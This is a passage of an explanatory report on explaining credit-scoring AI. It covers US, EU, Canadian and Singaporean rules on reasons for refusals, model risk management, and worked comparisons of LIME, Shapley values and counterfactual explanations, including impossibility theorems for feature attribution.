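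The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022, it stated that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023, it warned lenders against choosing the nearest item on the sample form when that item wasn't the real reason. For example, if a model refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

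Circulars are weaker than regulations because the bureau can withdraw them without the consultation it needs to change a rule. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on either circular. The commentary already requires lenders that use scoring systems to disclose the factors that actually lowered the score.

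### Whether a reason is also a prediction

The CJEU held that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people comment on a decision and contest it. The applicant doesn't need to predict anything to do that. Suppose the bank's records still include a car loan that she has paid off. Once she knows that her debts led to the refusal, she can send proof of repayment and ask for the decision to be reversed. Her complaint doesn't depend on how the model treats other people or how it will treat her next year. If the law required explanations that let people predict decisions, banks would have to disclose much more of their models, and they would object that competitors could copy the models.

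The problem with this argument is that a counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what to change. When she reads that the bank would have approved her with debt payments of €1,120, she may pay off enough debt to lower her payments by €140 a month and apply again. She would then, understandably, be treating the explanation as a prediction. American legislators expected applicants to use reasons in a similar way. When Congress added the notice requirement in 1976, the Senate committee wanted rejected applicants to learn where their credit was deficient. Yet the US notice is less useful for this than the European letter, because it can tell her to reduce her debts without saying by how much.

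The prediction in the letter covers only her own file, with one figure changed and the same model in use. The bank can test it immediately by changing the figure and running the model again. She may learn little from it about other applicants, because a letter that gave only the debt figure would fit both models from the earlier example. If the letter added that two years in her job would also have led to approval, she could rule out the model that refuses everyone above 40% and would have good reason to expect the bank to approve the man with ten years in his job. The European rules do not clearly require that extra sentence, and the US rules do not require it at all.

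The prediction may also become outdated. If the applicant returns six months later with payments of €1,120, the bank may have retrained the model and lowered the limit to 35%. It would then refuse her again, even though its explanation of the first refusal was true. None of these laws makes the bank honour the old limit. The bank could help her by stating how long it expects to keep the current rule, or by promising to apply it to her if she returns within six months. Without such a commitment, she can still use the explanation to contest the first refusal, but planning her finances around it is risky.

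## What supervisors and standards require about limits and expected performance

The bank's supervisor, unlike the refused applicant, has to consider all of the model's decisions, including future ones, because enough bad loans can ruin a bank. An organisation that buys an AI system similarly needs to know what the system does badly before relying on it. Most of the rules for supervisors and buyers therefore concern weaknesses and future behaviour, the second and third clauses of DARPA's definition.

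Banks and insurers deal with these questions through *model risk management*, which means documenting, validating, monitoring and governing their models. Its rules predate the current interest in explainability, and many don't contain the word.

### What officials mean by explainability

A survey of these rules comes from the Financial Stability Institute, an arm of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, give their own views and not the bank's. They found no agreed definition of explainability and collected several official ones:

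- US regulators define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs".
- The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wants people affected by an outcome to get easily understood information about how the system reached it.
- The International Association of Insurance Supervisors asks for understandable, transparent and relevant insights into how a system makes decisions or predictions.
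- The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, means the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms.

A bank could satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. A technical account of how the loan model combines income, debts and time in a job would meet the US definition, but the applicant, the person the OECD has in mind, might not understand it. None of the four definitions refers to the model's errors or its future behaviour.

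Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it did so, and they point out that NIST, the US standards agency, uses the words the other way round. A bank and its software supplier could therefore sign a contract that promises explainability and expect different things from it.

### Requirements under other names

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six sets of guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Only a couple mention explainability explicitly. In the others, it is implicit in rules on governance, documentation, validation and monitoring.

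For the loan model, those rules mean roughly the following. The bank's directors must understand the model well enough to challenge it. Its developers must write down its theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. Validators who didn't build the model must judge whether its design is sound. Loan officers should be able to question its assumptions when the results make no sense, and somebody must watch for changes in the bank's business that make the model less reliable. To judge the model's logic and design, the bank needs some insight into how the model produces its results. It can find many of the limitations, and most signs of deterioration, by keeping good records of results.

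The rules are strictest for the models that are hardest to explain. A bank has to rate each model's risk, and complexity raises the rating, which leads to more frequent and intensive checks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find this ironic, but it also seems sensible, because a simple scorecard needs little extra explanation.

Models from outside suppliers are a harder problem. In a 2024 survey by UK regulators, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models. Supervisors disagree about how to treat such models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a model unfit for its purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it. Japan's regulator accepts validation on the best information available. The US guidance of 2011 let banks rely more on benchmarking and sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and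 observing how the outputs change). In Japan and the US, then, a bank could already partly make up for not knowing how a model worked by testing its behaviour.

Some rules also require banks to follow a set procedure whenever they change a model, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that nobody has settled what counts as a change to an AI model. If the loan model adjusts its debt limit every week as new repayment records come in, a validation report from January may be a poor guide to what the model does in December.

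### When better performance can excuse a weaker explanation

In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, wrote that a bank's risk estimates inspire no confidence if they come from a "black box" that the bank's own staff do not understand well. The Dutch supervisors have since noted that an AI model may produce an unintuitive estimate that turns out to be more accurate, even though capital rules require a model's projections to be "plausible and intuitive".

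Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors first require developers to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones across scenarios with substantially different inputs. Supervisors could then permit a model that falls short of the explainability standard if the shortfall is limited and the model's performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". They would also consider how risky the use is. The bank would have to add safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether the outputs stay consistent, human oversight, and an automatic circuit breaker that stops the model in extreme conditions.

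Suppose a scorecard and a neural network each approve 10,000 applicants, and 400 of the scorecard's borrowers default compared with 300 of the network's. If the network also does better on records from a recession, the bank has a reasonable case for using it. But default figures don't show whether the network relies on postcodes in a way that amounts to unlawful discrimination. To check that, the bank would have to compare results for different groups or examine which factors drive the decisions. It would also have to give each refused applicant the reasons for her refusal, whatever the supervisor had agreed to.

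The proposal's weak point is its condition that the shortfall be limited. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves report that there is no universally accepted metric of whether an explanation is correct or complete. A supervisor would therefore have to guess how much explainability is lost, even though they could measure the gain in performance quite precisely.

They make a separate proposal for models that help determine how much capital a bank must hold to absorb losses. The minimum depends on the bank's *risk-weighted assets*, in which riskier loans count for more. Some banks are allowed to calculate the weights with their own models, which gives them a reason to prefer models that make loans look safe. The international Basel III rules limit this benefit with an *output floor*, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets from its own models must be at least 72.5% of the total under the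 standard method.

Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are €100 million under the standard method and €60 million under its own model. With a basic capital requirement of 8%, the model alone would let the bank hold €4.8 million in capital. The floor, set at 72.5% of the standard figure, raises that to €5.8 million. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a stricter floor for complex AI models. At 85%, for example, the bank would need €6.8 million.

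A floor works even if nobody understands the model, because it limits how far the bank's capital cushion can shrink when the model underestimates risk for any reason. But it doesn't help anyone find the mistake, or help people the model wrongly refuses.

### The US guidance of April 2026

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The three agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

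The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theories. The guidance therefore probably covers the loan rule about debts and time in a job if software derived it from repayment records. It may not cover the same rule if an experienced loan officer wrote it, although each applicant would get the same decision either way.

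One of the three components of validation is a check of *conceptual soundness*, in which the bank examines the model's design, assumptions, choice of data and early tests. The agencies accept that examining the underlying theory won't suit every model, and suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. Because these are alternatives, a bank could defend a neural network by showing that it compares well with an established scorecard, without explaining how the network reaches its decisions. Benchmarking is weakest where the two models disagree, since the comparison alone doesn't show which one is right.

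*Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what later happened. If the model estimated that 3% of approved borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank should look for the cause and consider adjusting or rebuilding the model. Each bank decides how large an error calls for action. The third component, *ongoing monitoring*, checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change.

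Supervisors approach the clause about future behaviour by asking whether a model performs "as expected". To answer, a bank needs a forecast, but the forecast can be about totals. A bank might predict next year's default rate to within half a percentage point without knowing whether the model will approve the man with ten years in his job. DARPA's test involved a different skill, predicting what a system would do in a new situation. The forecast of totals is probably more useful to a supervisor whose main concern is whether the bank stays solvent.

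The guidance is not compulsory, and the agencies state that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", though they may still act against legal violations or unsafe practices resulting from poor model risk management. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the change as a shift to a more flexible, principles-based approach. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's examiners' handbook on the subject. The 2021 edition of the handbook had called for a judgement on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. US banks now have less official text on explainability for ordinary loan models than they had a year earlier.

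### Generative AI and agents

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers the bank's loan model but not the language model that drafts the bank's refusal letters. The agencies expect banks to use their general risk management to choose suitable controls for such systems.

The behaviour of these systems is also the hardest to forecast. A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that a model's future behaviour and the extent of its abilities remain difficult to assess even when its developer publishes its internal parameters.

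In April the OCC said that the agencies would issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". The consultancy CRA (2026) still called the request "planned" in July. The FDIC has published a request of its own, but it concerns examinations of banks' information technology, as FedScoop reported in *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Supervisors have meanwhile been asking banks directly whether they can audit an AI agent's decisions, keep it within its authority and shut it down, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report, which the Khaleej Times published as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

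In November 2026 the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners, mainly about generative and agentic AI. It uses the term "super intelligence", which an executive order has made the federal government's name for AI in general. The framework is meant to help examiners apply their judgement and imposes no new requirements on banks.

Explainability is one of seven factors in the OCC's illustrative method for rating a use of AI. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the others, which include how serious and reversible a decision is and how independently the system acts. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the examiner assesses explainability by asking whether someone can trace an output to a rationale that is good enough for legal duties, such as giving applicants reasons in adverse-action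 notices. Real-time credit decisions fall in the highest of four risk tiers, and AI-assisted underwriting in the second.

A well-explained system can still be risky. The OCC points out that a simple rules-based agent with permission to start transactions could be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

Under the framework, Steptoe reports, validating a model once may not be enough if its outputs vary or a supplier keeps changing it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. If a bank's language model invents an interest rate in one letter out of 10,000, its average performance will look excellent, but the customer who relies on that letter may lose money.

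### Canada and Singapore

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) issued the final version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025, effective 1 May 2027. The 2023 draft went further than most of the rules Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed, because it expected validators to make sure the relevant people could understand a model.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore opened a consultation on guidelines for AI risk management in November 2025. Its earlier review of banks had found a general lack of established methods for explaining generative AI outputs, and that correct answers to test a system against were hard to obtain for some new uses. The lack of correct answers limits how far measured performance can replace an explanation. For example, there may be no single correct summary of a customer's complaint, whereas a bank can eventually find out whether a borrower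 repaid.

### What a supplier must tell a buyer in the EU

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use.

These instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy it reached in testing, the accuracy that deployers can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the provider must report how the system performs for particular groups of people. It must describe any changes it planned in advance, as well as the measures for human oversight. For a loan model, part of the instructions might read:

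> We tested this system on 40,000 loans from 2024 and 2025. Of the borrowers it rated as safe, 3% defaulted within a year, and you can expect a similar rate among salaried applicants. Among the self-employed, the rate was 7%. We have not tested the system on people under 21 or in a recession. We will update it every six months, and the debt limit may move by up to five percentage points.

With this information, the bank would know where the model is weak, roughly how many defaults to plan for, and that the 40% limit may not last. It still couldn't predict which applicants the model would refuse. The article requires providers to state the system's accuracy, but to describe its ability to help explain its output only "where applicable". A provider with thorough test results and a modest explanation tool is therefore in a better position than one with an elegant tool and no test results.

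The AI Omnibus postponed Article 13, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The exception for systems already in use before those dates also applies to Article 13, so a bank may have to rely on its contract to get the same information about an older model.

### NIST's four principles and the ISO specification

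NIST published the final version of its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021, after the consultation to which Accenture had responded. The principles describe what an explainable system should do:

- *Explanation*: it provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the people it is intended for can understand the explanation.
- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
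- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Under NIST's third principle, an explanation should faithfully reflect how the system reached its decision. NIST separates this from the accuracy of the decision itself, so a bank can give a true account of a mistaken refusal.

Only the fourth principle is about weaknesses. In NIST's example, a system that identifies birds should report that it found no bird when shown an apple, and should decline to name the species when a picture of a bird is too blurred. A loan model could likewise pass an application to a loan officer if the applicant's whole income came from abroad, or if its estimate of the chance of repayment was very near the cut-off. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the insurance supervisors' association similarly advises that a system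 should fail safely or hand over to a person when it can't provide enough confidence in unexpected conditions.

This protects people one case at a time, but it doesn't give the supervisor a list of the model's weaknesses beforehand. It also depends on the system detecting that a case is unusual, so a safeguard triggered by low confidence would not have stopped the overconfident custody advice described earlier. NIST's principles are voluntary and set no minimum score, so an organisation that adopts them still has to decide how confident the system must be.

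ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 technical specification from two international standards bodies, is more of a guide to methods. It matches approaches to explanation with the aims of different groups, such as developers, users and regulators, across a system's life. A bank could use it to choose one method for its validators and another for applicants. Like the NIST principles, it is voluntary.

### The texts compared

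Article 13 is the only legislation in this table. The future-behaviour column shows what each text calls for instead of DARPA's "understanding of how they will behave".

| Text | Reasons for decisions | Strengths and weaknesses | Future behaviour | Evidence it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, 2025 (proposals) | Yes, with limited exceptions | Yes, through documentation and validation | Stability tests and monitoring | Several explanation methods together; for an exception, clearly better performance plus safeguards |
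| SR 26-2, 2026 (non-binding) | Optional: interpretability measures are one way to check soundness | Yes | Performance against the bank's own expectations | Benchmarking, comparison with real outcomes, monitoring |
| OCC examiner framework, 2026 (non-binding) | Yes, as one of seven risk factors | Yes, including rare failures | Repeated testing and monitoring | A rationale that meets legal duties, test results, working human oversight |
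| OSFI E-23 (from May 2027) | In the draft, validators check that the relevant people understand the model | Yes, through documentation and validation | Monitoring | Independent validation and monitoring records |
| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027 for credit scoring) | Where applicable | Yes, for particular groups where appropriate | Expected accuracy and planned changes | Test results and stated limits in the instructions for use |
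| NIST's four principles, 2021 (voluntary) | Yes, and they must be accurate | Partly: the system recognises cases beyond its limits | No | No set test or minimum score |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254, 2025 (voluntary) | Yes | As a possible aim of an explanation | No set requirement | A method suited to the audience and its aims |

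## How a past output is explained, and what the explanation leaves open

Laws and supervisors can require the bank to give reasons, but mostly leave the bank to work out how to find them. For a large neural network, the bank needs a post hoc method. Three common ones are LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations. LIME and Shapley values are forms of *feature attribution*, which assigns each input feature a share of the output.

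Two very small models are enough to compare the methods. Suppose the bank scores applicants on two yes-or-no features. A is 1 if debt payments exceed 40% of income, and B is 1 if the applicant has been in her job for less than two years. Both features are 1 for the refused applicant and 0 for a reference applicant with low debts and a long-held job. The bank refuses anyone who scores 0.1 or more.

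- Model 1 scores 0.2A + 0.2B.
- Model 2 scores 0.4AB, meaning 0.4 times A times B.

Both models give the refused applicant 0.4 and the reference applicant 0, but model 1 refuses people with either problem, while model 2 refuses only people with both.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. They reasoned that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply near one particular case. LIME needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. To explain a refusal, the bank's software would:

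1. make many altered copies of the application
2. run the model on each copy and record the score
3. weight each copy by how close it is to the real application
4. fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the copies and their scores
5. report the coefficients of that simple model as the explanation.

Formally, the explanation $\xi(x)$ is the simple model that does best on two criteria at once:

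$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the application, $f$ is the bank's model, and $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, for example by ruling out any $g$ with more than ten features. Ribeiro and colleagues measured the mismatch as

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

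where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the same copy in simplified yes-or-no form, and $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original. The closeness weight $\pi_x(z)$ falls as that distance grows, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls.

The application in the loan example has only four possible versions. Suppose the real one gets a weight of 1 and each changed feature halves the weight. For model 1, LIME recovers the exact rule, 0.2A + 0.2B. For model 2, its best fit is roughly 0.27A + 0.27B − 0.18. This gives the applicant 0.36 instead of 0.4, because no sum of separate effects can reproduce a rule that applies only when both problems are present.

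Someone who saw the whole formula for model 2 could work out that the applicant would score about 0.09 with low debts, just under the cut-off, and would correctly expect an approval. But an explanation that lists only the features and their coefficients leaves out the −0.18. The reader would learn from either list that debts and time in the job counted equally against her. If the bank had chosen a $\sigma$ so large that all four versions counted almost equally, even the coefficients would have been nearly the same, at about 0.2 each. An applicant cannot know which $\sigma$ the bank used.

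Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest showing the user an estimate of how well the simple model fits the altered copies. Here, the loan officer would see a perfect fit for model 1 and an imperfect one for model 2, and would at least know that the list leaves something out about model 2.

### Shapley values: dividing the score among the features

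Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their method, SHAP, on Shapley values from game theory. The idea is to start from the reference applicant, switch the features to the refused applicant's values one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the score. Because the order can matter, the method averages over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

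The share of feature $i$ is $\phi_i$. $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of features that doesn't include $i$, and $|F|$ and $|S|$ are their sizes. $v(S)$ is the model's score when the features in $S$ have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

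Two features can be switched in only two orders. In model 1, switching A first raises the score from 0 to 0.2, and switching it second raises the score from 0.2 to 0.4, so its average contribution is 0.2. In model 2, switching A first changes nothing, because B is still 0, but switching it second raises the score from 0 to 0.4, so the average is again 0.2. The same holds for B, so each feature gets 0.2 in both models.

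Suppose the applicant pays off enough debt to set A to 0. Model 1 gives her 0.2 and still refuses her, while model 2 gives her 0 and approves her. The two explanations of her original refusal were identical and correctly calculated, but the models make opposite decisions when she reapplies. The explanations don't show this difference because they average contributions, and 0.2 and 0.2 have the same mean as 0 and 0.4.

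Lundberg and Lee compare the applicant with an average over the data instead of one reference person. If half of past applicants had each problem, independently of the other, model 1 would give each feature 0.10 and model 2 would give each 0.15. But the applicant still couldn't tell from a value of 0.15 whether clearing her debts would be enough.

SHAP's main attraction is mathematical. Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that add up feature shares, only Shapley values have three properties:

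- *Local accuracy*: the shares and the starting score add up to the model's actual output.
- *Missingness*: a feature that is absent from the case gets no share.
- *Consistency*: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share doesn't fall.

LIME's fit for model 2 lacks the first property, because it gives the applicant 0.36 instead of 0.4. Lundberg and Lee also show that LIME's procedure yields Shapley values if the copies get a particular set of weights, and they call this version Kernel SHAP. The three properties make the division of the score consistent, but they don't ensure that the shares predict what happens when a feature changes.

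With 20 features, the calculation covers more than a million groups of features, so software usually samples them or exploits the structure of a particular type of model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes how Kernel SHAP represents an absent feature by filling in values from other people's records. Kernel SHAP may therefore score a 22-year-old with 20 years in the same job, in which case the explanation partly depends on how the model treats impossible combinations of values.

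Rewriting SHAP values as prose may not make them more useful. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found that fluent text generated from these values did not improve judgements about an energy-forecasting model, although the judges were language models, not people.

### Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change that flips the decision

A counterfactual explanation, such as the €1,120 debt figure in the refusal letter, doesn't divide up the score. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out a way to calculate one. The software searches for an altered application that is as close as possible to the original and gets the desired score:

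$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

In this formula, $x$ is the original application, $x'$ is the altered one, $f_w$ is the model with its internal weights $w$ held fixed, and $y'$ is the desired score. The distance between the two applications is $d$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises missing the desired score. In practice, the software finds the best $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and repeats the search until the score is close enough to $y'$.

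"Close" has no obvious meaning when one feature is in euros and another in years. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k \in F} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $x_k$ and $x'_k$ are the old and new values of feature $k$, and $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is its median absolute deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the median. A change of €100 therefore counts for little if incomes vary widely. This distance also favours changing a few features and leaving the rest alone, which makes the explanation easier to read.

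Two explanations of the same prediction can both be true but name different features, depending on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 3.1, an exam score of 39 and a slightly above-average prediction. The researchers searched for the smallest change to the student's data that would make the prediction exactly average. With a plain distance that ignored the features' different scales, the search lowered the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. With a distance adjusted for scale, it left the grade average alone and lowered the exam score to 34.

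For the loan, a counterfactual explanation does distinguish model 1 from model 2. Under model 1 the applicant must both reduce her debts and stay in her job longer, while under model 2 either change is enough. But like the refusal letter, a counterfactual that mentions only her debts fits two different rules, model 2 and a model 3 that scores 0.4A and ignores time in the job. The last two columns of the table show the applicant after she has reduced her debts, and the man with high debts and ten years in his job.

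| Model | Shapley values for debts and job | Smallest change that leads to approval | Applicant with lower debts | Man with high debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 0.2A + 0.2B | 0.2 and 0.2 | Both | Refused | Refused |
| 2: 0.4AB | 0.2 and 0.2 | Either | Approved | Approved |
| 3: 0.4A | 0.4 and 0 | Debts | Approved | Refused |

Shapley values would distinguish model 2 from model 3 but not from model 1. If a bank gave both kinds of explanation and listed every smallest change, a reader could tell all three models apart. That works because the example has only two features and three candidate models. With 20 yes-or-no features there are over a million possible applications, and a handful of explanations would give no information about most of them.

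Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals for this reason. They also caution that a feature's absence from a counterfactual explanation is not evidence that the model ignores it. In the law school example, the explanations for Black students included changing their race, which showed that the network used it. The explanations for white students didn't mention race, although the network was the same.

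They also accept that a counterfactual can guide someone's next application only if the model stays much the same. Even then, features in real life don't change one at a time. If the applicant lowers her debt ratio by moving to a better-paid job, her time in the job goes back to zero, and Model 1 would reject her again.

### Disagreement and instability

Many data scientists run more than one explanation method on the same decision and get conflicting answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a refused loan for which two explanations differed on whether a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal or against it.

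The people interviewed cared mainly about which features ranked highest, their order and the direction of their effects, so Krishna and colleagues based their measures on these. One measure is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. If one method lists debts, income and time in the job, and another lists debts, income and postcode, the agreement is two out of three. In a separate study, they showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

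*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites measurements by Krishna and colleagues in which the median correlation between the rankings was below 0.5 for methods widely treated as interchangeable, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It argues that much of this disagreement isn't an error, because the methods calculate different things. In the loan example, LIME gives debts 0.27 in model 2 and Shapley attribution gives 0.2, and both are right by their own definitions. A researcher can resolve the conflict by checking that both methods use the same output, features and baseline, but the applicant can't, because her letter lists the "main reasons" without the definition of "main" that the bank used.

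An explanation method can also be unstable, giving different answers when it shouldn't. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs can produce different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified several sources of uncertainty in how LIME fits its simple model. In a test on synthetic data, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME. SHAP's explanations can still change with choices that seem purely clerical. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites experiments in which grouping ages into bands changed the importance SHAP gave to features, and such recoding could do this even when the trained model stayed the same.

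*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), whose result bears most directly on prediction, tested LIME and SHAP on sets of models with similar accuracy. Both methods correctly identified the most important features in most cases, but neither fully captured the direction in which the output moved when a feature changed. A loan officer could therefore learn that debts matter a great deal and still be wrong about whether a particular change would help.

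Explanations also depend on which model the bank chose. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models that made the same predictions but belonged to different families, such as decision trees and linear models. In 35.4% of comparisons, the correlation between their SHAP feature rankings was below 0.5. Models from the same family agreed much more closely. This is a single-author preprint, so the exact figure needs confirmation, but the finding is plausible. Two models can reach the same decisions in different ways, so the disagreement doesn't imply that SHAP was wrong. The reasons listed for the applicant describe the bank's model and may not describe what makes people like her a credit risk.

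Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's owner can manipulate explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem in the loan example extends beyond its two formulas. They asked whether a feature's attribution alone is enough to tell how the model responds to a small change in that feature, such as whether slightly lower debt payments would reduce or raise the applicant's risk score.

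Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the share it would have got on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, both meet these conditions.

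The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. The family of possible models must be flexible enough that, for any behaviour near the applicant, some model in the family behaves that way and continues in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size are flexible enough. The loan example illustrates the theorem, but the theorem doesn't cover it, because A and B can only be 0 or 1 and so don't vary continuously.

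When debts are a model's only feature, completeness assigns them the whole difference between the applicant's score and the average score. If she scores 0.4 and the average is 0.1, debts get 0.3, whether her score would rise or fall if her debts increased. A positive attribution therefore doesn't mean that more of the feature raises the score, and an attribution of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature.

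Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a statement about tests. Suppose a loan officer uses the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the model. *Specificity* is the chance that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the chance that she rejects it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that

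$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A perfect test would score 1 on both, but a coin toss, which scores 0.5 on both, already reaches the theorem's limit. The proof shows that for any attribution value and any local behaviour, some model has both. So there are always two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant even though the feature has exactly the same attribution in each. Changing the baseline doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the new one.

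This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that attributions mislead on every model, or that the models in the proof ever arise from real training. Someone who knows more about the model than its attributions may do better than chance. If the model is linear, the common methods describe it correctly. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or the *gradient*, which is the slope of the model's output at the applicant's position. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably answers questions about sufficiently small changes.

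They also tested whether attributions mislead only in the worst case. For a family of simple curves with randomly chosen coefficients, the attribution had the opposite sign to the true slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained neural networks on five standard tables of data, including one on credit approvals, and three sets of images. They used the attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on images. These results suggest that the problem the theorem describes also arises in practice. But the networks were small and each test used only 20 examples per dataset, so the experiments don't settle how attributions perform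 on a bank's real model.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the model directly. Anyone who can run it can change the feature many times and watch the output. They calculate that, if the model's output doesn't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, with more than 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For one feature, their formula requires five runs to reach 92% sensitivity. In the loan example, a single run with A set to 0 distinguishes model 1 from model 2, but the applicant can't run the model herself unless the bank lets her.

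*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers another solution, which is to attribute outputs to groups of features. It proves that standard attributions to single features fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that group attributions can succeed where these fail. For model 2, such an explanation could assign the whole 0.4 to "high debts together with a short time in the job". The applicant would then know that the two problems matter in combination.

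### Interpretable models instead of explanations

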